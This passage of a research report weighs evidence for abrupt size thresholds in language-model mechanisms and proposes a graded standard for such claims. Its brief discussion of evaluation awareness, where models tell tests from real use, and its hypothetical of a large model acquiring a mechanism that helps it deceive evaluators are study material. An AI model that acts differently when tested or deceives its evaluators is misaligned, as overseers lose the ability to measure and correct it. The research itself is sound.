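Training may also matter more than size. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models to classify conversations as tests or real use. AUROC rose by only about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters, while instruction tuning added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a model family. At that rate, a model would have to be between 5 and 270 times larger to gain as much as it does from instruction tuning. Many models did much worse on prompts designed so that their format no longer revealed the answer.

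The mechanism may change with size. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, compared six models and concluded that smaller ones rely on a prompt's format, while larger ones often reason about its context. If so, a single curve fitted to all the scores combines the effects of two mechanisms, and the smaller models may provide little information about the size at which the second appears.

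### Predicting a mechanism within one training run

Researchers have had more success predicting when a mechanism will form during training. Induction heads are a convenient test because they depend on a head that forms earlier and attends to the previous token. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their seed and used the formation of this earlier head as a warning sign. Induction followed a median of 975 steps later, or about 15% of training. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

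Howe then tested the rule, unchanged, on 20 new runs, half with a wider network and half with a different artificial language. Induction appeared within the predicted interval in 19 of them. But in a third language, where attending to the previous token was useful in itself, the rule also predicted induction in all ten runs where Howe had prevented the model from learning it. A stricter rule, which also required early signs of copying in the output, gave no false alarms in those ten runs. With only ten runs, the actual rate of false alarms could still be as high as 26%.

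The warning time also changed with the learning rate and batch size. Across 80 runs, the alarm typically came after 84% of the steps that induction took to appear, so the forecast extended to only about 1.2 times the training already completed.

In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) used the same earlier part to estimate when induction appears in released models. After fitting a constant on five Pythia models, Dong predicted the timing in six others with a median error of 5%. The test left little room for a large error, because five of the six were versions trained on deduplicated data and Pythia models vary little in when induction appears. In the five that Howe examined, it appeared between the same two public checkpoints, at about 1.07 and 2.1 billion tokens, so the exact time depends on interpolation.

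It is even possible to make a prediction before training starts. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* estimates the number of parameter updates before induction heads form as

U = T / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

where B is the number of sequences in a batch, C is the number of tokens in each sequence and T is a constant. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by about 23% but increases the number of tokens by about 55%. Across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, adding model size did not significantly improve the prediction.

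| Study | What it predicted | What it held out | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues | Loss at which an ability appears | Models with 7 and 13 billion parameters | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Accuracy already above chance | Larger training runs | Up to 6.7 times the compute |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | Evaluation awareness | No models | Not tested |
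| Howe | When induction forms in a run | New runs and settings | About 1.2 times the steps completed |
| Dong | When induction forms in a run | Six Pythia models | From the earlier part to induction |

None of these studies used smaller models alone to predict that a mechanism would appear in a larger one. The successful forecasts of induction also depended on researchers already knowing its parts. Researchers wouldn't know which earlier part to watch if nobody had yet studied the mechanism.

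### Applying a threshold to the newest models

Even if careful experiments established a threshold at 20 billion parameters for one model family, a forecaster would struggle to apply it to the most capable models, because leading developers seldom publish parameter counts. A published count may also be ambiguous. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some parameters are active for each token, so a model with 100 billion total parameters and 10 billion active ones would be above the threshold by the first count and below it by the second. Chaudhary and colleagues mention this problem and add that outsiders can't examine the activations of closed models. The developer has access to both the parameter counts and the activations, so a threshold in parameters is mainly useful to the company that built the model.

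Better training also moves thresholds to smaller models. OpenLLaMA's first and second versions differ only in their training data, yet Snell and colleagues found that the second began to succeed on MMLU at a higher loss on the same text, meaning that weaker models could succeed. They correctly predicted this order from the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints. If the compute needed for a mechanism halved every year, and developers scaled parameters with the square root of compute, a threshold at 27 billion parameters would fall to about 13.5 billion in two years and 7 billion in four. Measuring thresholds by loss instead of size doesn't fully solve this problem. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss corresponds to capability across architectures and even tokenizers as long as the pretraining data stay fixed, but developers often change their data between releases.

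Successive releases usually differ in many ways besides parameter count. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can substantially change scores without changing pretraining compute, so models with similar pretraining compute can perform very differently. A large rise in a benchmark score from one release to the next therefore doesn't show that anything appeared at a particular parameter count.

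### Testing often enough to catch a transition

A developer who can't predict a transition may still catch it by testing models at closely spaced intervals. Suppose a company tests after every fourfold increase in training compute and increases parameters and training tokens in proportion, so compute grows with the square of model size. A mechanism with a transition width of 9 in parameters needs an 81-fold increase in compute to go from 10% to 90%, so at least three tests would fall within the rise. With a width of 1.3, the rise takes only a 1.7-fold increase in compute, and there is a 62% chance that no test falls within it, in which case the company would see the mechanism absent in one test and fully present in the next.

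Anthropic's safety framework has used thresholds based on capability rather than parameter count, so they still apply when training becomes more efficient. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recounts that the first version linked capability levels to required safeguards. Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. A later version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, allowed the company to deploy a model without the stronger safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

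That rule works well if capabilities grow gradually, because a low score then means the threshold is some distance away. But if a capability depends on a mechanism that appears abruptly, a model just below the transition could score as low as one far below it. Fine-tuning the models before the test, as Snell and colleagues did, could reveal some of the difference between them.

Anthropic substantially revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from July 8, includes provisions for the scope, timing and external review of risk reports. Periodic reports can take account of many kinds of evidence, but companies still need closely spaced tests if a transition is narrow. How companies handle this may also affect the law, since GovAI says such frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and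 the EU AI Act.

### The cost of a false threshold and of a missed one

A false threshold can lead people to skip necessary tests on models below it and to prepare for problems that don't occur in models above it. For example, someone who relied on the claimed threshold for activation outliers at 6.7 billion parameters would have expected 8-bit arithmetic to work well on a 125-million-parameter model, which it badly damaged, and to fail on a 52-billion-parameter model, which lost almost no performance.

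A developer who dismisses a real threshold gets no warning before reaching it. They might assume that flat results from small models will continue, and release a large model with a mechanism that nobody had looked for. If that mechanism helped the model deceive its evaluators or find software vulnerabilities, the first evidence of it might be an incident. Snell and colleagues note that policymakers need time to prepare for such capabilities, and that predicting them only as far as four times the current compute may not give enough warning when the stakes are high.

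The argument for acting on weak evidence is that a severe harm can outweigh a low probability. Let p be the probability that the threshold is real, H the harm if nobody prepares, r the share of that harm that a precaution would prevent, and c the precaution's cost. The precaution is worthwhile on average if

p · r · H > c

If the harm is 1,000 times the cost of the precaution, and the precaution would prevent a tenth of that harm, acting makes sense whenever p is above 1%. Waiting for a well-controlled set of training runs could take longer than developing the next model.

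The argument against is that p, r and H are often little more than guesses, and a large enough H can justify almost any precaution. Researchers can also easily produce apparent thresholds by comparing many tasks, scores and model families. If a developer acted on 100 claims that each had a 1% chance of being right, about 99 would be false alarms, which would take up staff time, delay useful systems and make people less willing to respond to the next warning.

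The amount of evidence needed should therefore depend on the action. Running a few extra tests on a planned model takes little effort, and even the Gemma rhyme result, which includes only one large model, could justify it. Stopping a training run is far more disruptive and requires better evidence. Exempting smaller models from testing also requires better evidence, because a mistaken exemption removes the tests that could reveal the mistake.

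## The evidence each claim requires

The evidence a claim needs depends on what it says and how people will use it. Two models are enough to test whether a larger model plans its rhymes and a smaller one doesn't, but testing whether planning appears abruptly at 20 billion parameters takes dozens of training runs. Published guidance on rigour in interpretability, such as the five principles in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), mostly concerns how to infer a mechanism inside a given model. The standard below is this report's own synthesis and extends that guidance to claims about model size.

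The table includes what would refute each claim, because researchers should decide that before they see any results. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) does this for claims about how models explain their own answers.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Two models differ | The same causal intervention in both, with controls, a direct test of the difference, and enough power to find the mechanism in the model that seems to lack it | The mechanism turns up in that model at another position or with more prompts, or a control has a similar effect |
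| 2. The mechanism grows with size in a family | At least four sizes and a continuous measure, with an interval for each size | A reversal at an untested size, or a trend that disappears under another reasonable measure |
| 3. Size causes the growth | The same data and recipe at every size, several seeds, and token counts varied separately from parameters | Small models acquire the mechanism when trained for longer, or seeds differ as much as sizes do |
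| 4. The change is abrupt | Several sizes inside the rise, a steep curve that predicts held-out sizes better than a gradual one, agreement between measures, and the distribution across seeds | Models inside the gap show a slow rise, either in the mechanism's strength or in the share of runs that have it |
| 5. The threshold supports forecasts | A prediction registered before anyone tests a new size or family, and a stated axis on which the threshold transfers | The prediction fails, or the threshold moves along that axis |

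Raising a claim to the next grade takes a different kind of evidence, not just more of the same kind. A thousand extra patches on two models make the first claim more precise but don't support the other four. The higher grades usually need the evidence for the lower ones as well. Forecasting is a partial exception, because a prediction can succeed without anyone knowing whether size is the cause, as long as the new models resemble the old ones.

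### Showing that a mechanism is missing

When a mechanism is claimed to be present in one model and absent in another, the evidence for its absence is usually weaker. In an early version of the rhyme study, Jacopin sampled 20 lines per condition, too few to distinguish a rate near zero from anything below 40%. A reviewer asked for a power calculation, and Jacopin reran the experiment with far more lines. It became clear only then that steering at the line break was inserting the added word at the start of the next line.

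The number of trials can also overstate the evidence. *statistical suggestions for mech interp research and beyond*, a post on the forum LessWrong, advises that researchers can bend most statistical assumptions, but not independence. Repeated samples from one prompt are not independent. If there are n trials, with m on each prompt and a correlation of ρ between trials on the same prompt, they are worth about

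n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials. For Gemma-3-12B, Ma and Rui drew 20 samples from each of five prompt pairs and saw no switched rhymes. If ρ were 0.1, those 100 trials would be worth about 34, and the upper limit on the true rate would rise from about 4% to about 10%. Sampling once from each of 100 pairs would cost about the same and avoid the problem.

Researchers also need to run controls on both models. Jacopin patched each poem with its own activations, which should change nothing, and with activations from a poem that had the same rhyme, which should not change the rhyme. Another common control is to disable randomly chosen attention heads, but a single random choice can mislead. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that one random choice gave a score of 36% in a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, while eight more averaged 8%. It recommends trying at least five random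 choices whenever a control shows a large effect.

A stricter control runs the whole analysis on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that a probe can predict sentiment from an untrained language model with better than chance accuracy. With B random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so a p-value below 5% requires at least 20 networks. Researchers comparing model sizes should repeat this control at every size, because a wider random network gives a probe more features to use.

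If the claim concerns a circuit, the search for that circuit has to be stable. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeatedly resampled the prompts at random from the same set and searched for the circuit each time. Across three models and three tasks, two of the resulting circuits shared on average 56% of the connections that appeared in either. The circuits were less stable in Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters than in GPT-2 Small, so a difference between the circuits of a small and a large model could be noise from the search. Méloux et al. tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if this overlap is above 80% across at least 100 resamples.

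### Growth, cause and abruptness

A claim of growth requires at least four model sizes because three measurements are too likely to rise in order by chance. If size has no effect, three measurements will rise in order one time in six, four one time in 24, and five one time in 120. Researchers who try several measures will see accidental trends more often.

To show that size is the cause, researchers have to decide in advance what counts as the same mechanism in models of different shapes. Trott lists five ways in which components in two models may correspond: they may perform the same function, sit at a similar depth, form at a similar point in training, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region of weight space. For most claims about size, matching components by function is the right choice, because different heads can perform the same function in different runs.

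Abruptness also needs a cut-off. A workable rule is to call a change abrupt if the whole 95% interval for its transition width lies below 2, gradual if the whole interval lies above 2, and unresolved if the interval includes 2. The cut-off of 2 is a convention, and it should be lower if results from small models already suggest a narrow rise.

A claim that a change is gradual requires the same evidence as a claim that it is abrupt. Both require several model sizes within the range where the change occurs, and several seeds at each size. A straight line through a few widely spaced models is not enough to show that a change is gradual, and neither is a smooth average loss.

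If runs at the same size form two clusters, researchers should report the share of runs with the mechanism separately from its strength in those runs. A slow rise in that share as models get larger counts as a gradual change, even if each run has the mechanism either in full or not at all.

### Registering a prediction before the next model exists

Once a model is public, anyone can rerun an analysis on it until they get the answer they want. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers register the whole analysis and a rule for which models are eligible, then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. The paper concerns studies that use language models to label data, where a researcher can reword the prompt until a false effect appears. On two tasks with no real effect, rewording produced a false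 effect in 67 combinations of model and settings. In 49 of them, the same settings did not produce the effect on the next model. Someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited 14.5 days on average for a new model.

Patching requires access to a model's weights, so the wait for a suitable model family would probably be longer. A registration for rhyme planning might specify the next open family with at least four sizes between 5 and 40 billion parameters. It would also exclude models that rhyme too rarely for the test to work (Jacopin needed a rate of at least 15%). Because a new family also differs in its data and training recipe, this tests whether a threshold transfers, as the fifth grade requires, but can't show that size is the cause.

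Researchers have already registered predictions about the internals of networks. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud tested predictions about small recurrent networks on 300 new networks and rejected 13 of 15 hypotheses. Bugaud then tested the surviving mechanism on networks 12.5 times as large, without changing any settings, and the prediction held in all 160 cases. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a study of how different models represent the same things, fixes its predictions before scoring new models and lists every prediction that failed. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) lists the analyses that were not registered, so readers can give them less weight.

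Philosophers disagree about how much registration achieves. Rubin (2025) argues that it can help readers judge how severe a test was if severity depends on the procedure's error rate, as Deborah Mayo holds, but not if severity depends on what the theory itself predicts, as Karl Popper holds. Claims about thresholds fall mostly under Mayo's view, because researchers can search many tasks, scores and model families for a jump, and readers need to know how often that search would find one by chance.

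### Grading the outlier and planning claims

The 2022 outlier results tentatively support the second grade of claim within Meta's early models, where more dimensions became outliers as size increased. They don't support the third, because changing the training recipe at 6 billion parameters raised the number of outlier dimensions from zero to six. The threshold also failed as a forecast, because a 52-billion-parameter model lost almost no performance under 8-bit arithmetic.

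The evidence comparing planning at the line break in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-3-12B meets the first grade on the prompts tested. Patching the last word worked in both models, but patching the line break worked only in the larger one. The results don't reach the second grade, because only one of the four sizes shows an effect. Steering at the line break works in Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so a parameter threshold shared by all families looks unlikely.

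### A study that a university group could afford

Suppose that every model trains on 20 tokens per parameter. Compute is then

6 × N × 20N = 120N²

operations, so doubling the size of a model quadruples its cost. A run with 1 billion parameters takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, and a run with 27 billion takes 729 times as many. Small models are so much cheaper that they can supply most of the sizes and seeds. If each model is 1.41 times the size of the one below, it costs twice as much. A ladder of nine sizes, from 62 million to 1 billion parameters, therefore costs only about twice as much as its largest model.

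A good test task would be completing a sentence with the right name, because small models trained from some random seeds fail at it and researchers already know which kinds of attention head are involved. All models would have 16 layers, so that a jump couldn't come from reaching a minimum depth. Their width (the length of their internal vectors) would range from 576 to 2,304. The data, batch size and context length would stay the same, and the learning rate would follow a rule fixed in advance.

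| Purpose | Models | Cost, in runs at 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Locate the rise | Nine sizes from 62 million to 1 billion, with 5 seeds each | 10 |
| Measure its width | The two sizes on either side of the rise and three new ones between them, with 20 seeds each | 16, if the rise is between 354 and 500 million |
| Separate parameters from tokens | 250 million parameters on 20 billion tokens, and 1 billion on 5 billion, with 10 seeds each | 5 |
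| Test a registered forecast | Five sizes from 250 million to 1 billion on a second data mixture, with 5 seeds each | 10 |

The total compute is equivalent to about 41 runs at 1 billion parameters, which is as much as a single run at 6.4 billion and about 6% of one at 27 billion. It would take about 11,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s running at 40% of their peak speed. Most of the uncertainty comes from the second row, which falls to the equivalent of 4 runs at 1 billion parameters if the rise is between 177 and 250 million parameters, and grows to 65 if it is between 707 million and 1 billion.

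The third row matters a great deal for this mechanism because an apparent size threshold could easily be an effect of training length. In Pythia, the heads that copy a name formed after 2 to 8 billion tokens, which is the entire training budget of models with 100 to 400 million parameters in this ladder. The two models in the third row use equal compute. If the mechanism depends on parameters, the larger model should have it more often. If it depends on tokens, the smaller model should, since it trains on more of them.

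The main measure is how far patching the relevant heads shifts the difference in logits between the two names. The other measures are the share of answers that flip and the loss on names in ordinary text. Each model is tested once on each of 200 differently worded prompts. A run counts as having the mechanism if the whole interval for its logit shift lies above 0.5, the minimum effect size chosen in advance, and as lacking it if the whole interval lies below 0.5. Runs whose interval includes 0.5 are undecided, and the analysis should be repeated counting them first as having the mechanism and then as lacking it.

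**Stopping rule.** Checking the results repeatedly and stopping at a favourable moment produces false positives. Here, the researchers check the transition width only twice, after the first and second rows, and use 97.5% intervals to allow for the extra check. If the first check shows a gradual change, they skip the second row. Otherwise they train all 20 seeds and accept the result, even if it is "unresolved". For prompts within one model, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) offers intervals that remain valid whenever the researcher stops. It requires a score with fixed limits, so very large logit shifts would have to be capped.

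**Analysis.** Before training models at the three new sizes, the researchers register what a step and a gradual curve each predict there. After training, they compare how probable the results are under each prediction, and estimate the width of the change from all the runs. By a rough calculation, the first five seeds per size would usually be enough to show that a change with a true width of 4.3 is gradual. With the second row added, the researchers would usually identify a width of 1.3 as abrupt, but a width of 1.6 would probably remain unresolved.

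Each seed gives the same starting weights for the second data mixture as for the first, so the researchers can compare runs in pairs. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026), a precedent on a similar budget, registered four hypotheses about small language models and tested them across nine training settings, partly with five paired seeds per setting. Five is close to the minimum, because the probability that all five pairs differ in the predicted direction by chance is 1 in 32, or about 3%, compared with about 6% for four pairs.

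### Where to spend a larger budget

Extra seeds are more useful just below an apparent threshold than above it. For example, one 12-billion-parameter run might lack a mechanism that one 27-billion-parameter run has. The larger run has already shown that a model of that size can acquire the mechanism, and at 20 tokens per parameter, repeating it takes as much compute as five runs at 12 billion. If five new runs at 12 billion also lacked the mechanism, the upper bound on the probability of acquiring it at that size would fall from 95% to 39%. Extra sizes are most useful between the two already tested, once a few seeds have shown that the difference isn't due to chance.

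Instead of running a pilot study, researchers could use the 50 Pythia runs that van der Wal and colleagues compared to choose prompts and the smallest effect worth counting. Trott analysed 36 of these runs at 16 checkpoints each on a 2022 laptop. However, the model sizes are too far apart to measure a rise over a narrow range of sizes, and all the models were trained on the same number of tokens.

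Checkpoints from one run can replace some of the runs that vary the number of tokens, if the learning rate stays constant until a short decline at the end. Researchers can branch off at several points and finish each branch with its own decline. But these branches share a seed, so they don't count as independent runs. For mechanisms that form at a predictable time, a few seeds may be enough. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, the number of updates before induction heads formed had a standard deviation of roughly 2% to 16% across three seeds, depending on the batch size and context length.

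Partial retraining is useful mainly for models that are too large to train again. Resetting some layers of a 27-billion-parameter model and retraining it on 5% of its original tokens would take 5% of the compute of a full run, so ten versions would take half the compute of one new model. Chance clearly matters if the versions split into two clusters, but agreement among them is only weak evidence that new runs would agree, because the versions share everything learned in the other layers.

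### Objections to the standard

Nobody can afford to collect evidence of the third or fourth grade at the frontier. The first two grades need no new training if the models already exist, and many controls take little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that some need no more than one pass through the model. Developers also train series of small models to predict the loss of a large one, and could measure mechanisms in those models with little extra compute. A claim about frontier models may still have to stay at a low grade, because the existing evidence is no stronger when better evidence is too expensive to collect.

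The standard should not delay warnings, because it applies to how researchers word a claim, and they can publish a result that meets only the first grade on the day they find it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses. Officials may still treat a low grade as permission to ignore a warning. Authors can reduce this risk by stating separately how serious the harm would be if the claim were true.

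The hardest objection to answer is that results from many seeds of a small model may not carry over to large ones. Larger models might acquire a mechanism more reliably, so small models would overstate the role of chance. The limited evidence shows that variation persists at least into the low billions of parameters. *Physics of Language Models* found large differences in benchmark accuracy between seeds at 1.3 billion parameters. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether training first on artificial sequences helps a 3-billion-parameter model. Across three seeds, the ordinary model's average score varied by only 0.5 points, but the effect of the artificial sequences on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single seed could have suggested that they helped or that they hurt.

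Small studies can show how often a method finds false thresholds, and whether a threshold depends on parameter count or training tokens in the range they cover. They don't show how much runs vary at 27 billion parameters. To test whether this variation shrinks with size, researchers could measure it at 250 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters, register a prediction for 3 billion, and train three models of that size with different seeds. At 20 tokens per parameter, those three runs would use as much compute as 27 runs at 1 billion.

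### Wording for each grade

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, similarly match wording to evidence for single models. If a probe on one layer can predict whether a model will refuse a request, they would allow the claim that refusal is decodable from that layer. If an intervention changes how often the model refuses, they would allow "Intervening here changes refusal under tested conditions". They would not allow the claim that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result holds for new kinds of prompt.

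Negative results need the same care. Jacopin's phrase "not recovered" is a good example, and such a statement is more useful if it includes the smallest effect the test could have detected.

Authors can word their claims before they have any data. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026) registered the sentence it would publish under each possible verdict and sealed the file with a timestamp. Only 19 of its 108 criteria passed, and it reported that the evidence did not support its hypothesis. Authors fill in the figures marked with letters below.

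| Grade | Wording the evidence supports | Wording to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Patching the line break at the best single layer changed 63% of rhymes in the 27-billion-parameter model and almost none in the 12-billion-parameter model. On these prompts, the test could have detected a rate of A%." | "Planning emerges at 27 billion parameters." |
| 2 | "The effect increased with parameter count across the B sizes we tested in this family. The models also differ in training tokens and depth." | "Scale produces planning." |
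| 3 | "With data and recipe fixed, increasing the parameters from C to D raised the share of runs with the mechanism from E% to F%." | "Models below D parameters cannot learn this." |
| 4, abrupt | "Under this recipe, the share of runs with the mechanism rose from 10% to 90% over a factor of G in parameters, with a 95% interval that lies below 2." | "The mechanism switches on at D parameters in language models." |
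| 4, gradual | "The same rise took a factor of H in parameters, with a 95% interval that lies above 2." | "We saw no jump, so the mechanism grows smoothly." |
| 5 | "Before testing the new family, we predicted a threshold between J and K in loss per character. We found it at L." | "This threshold will hold for future models." |
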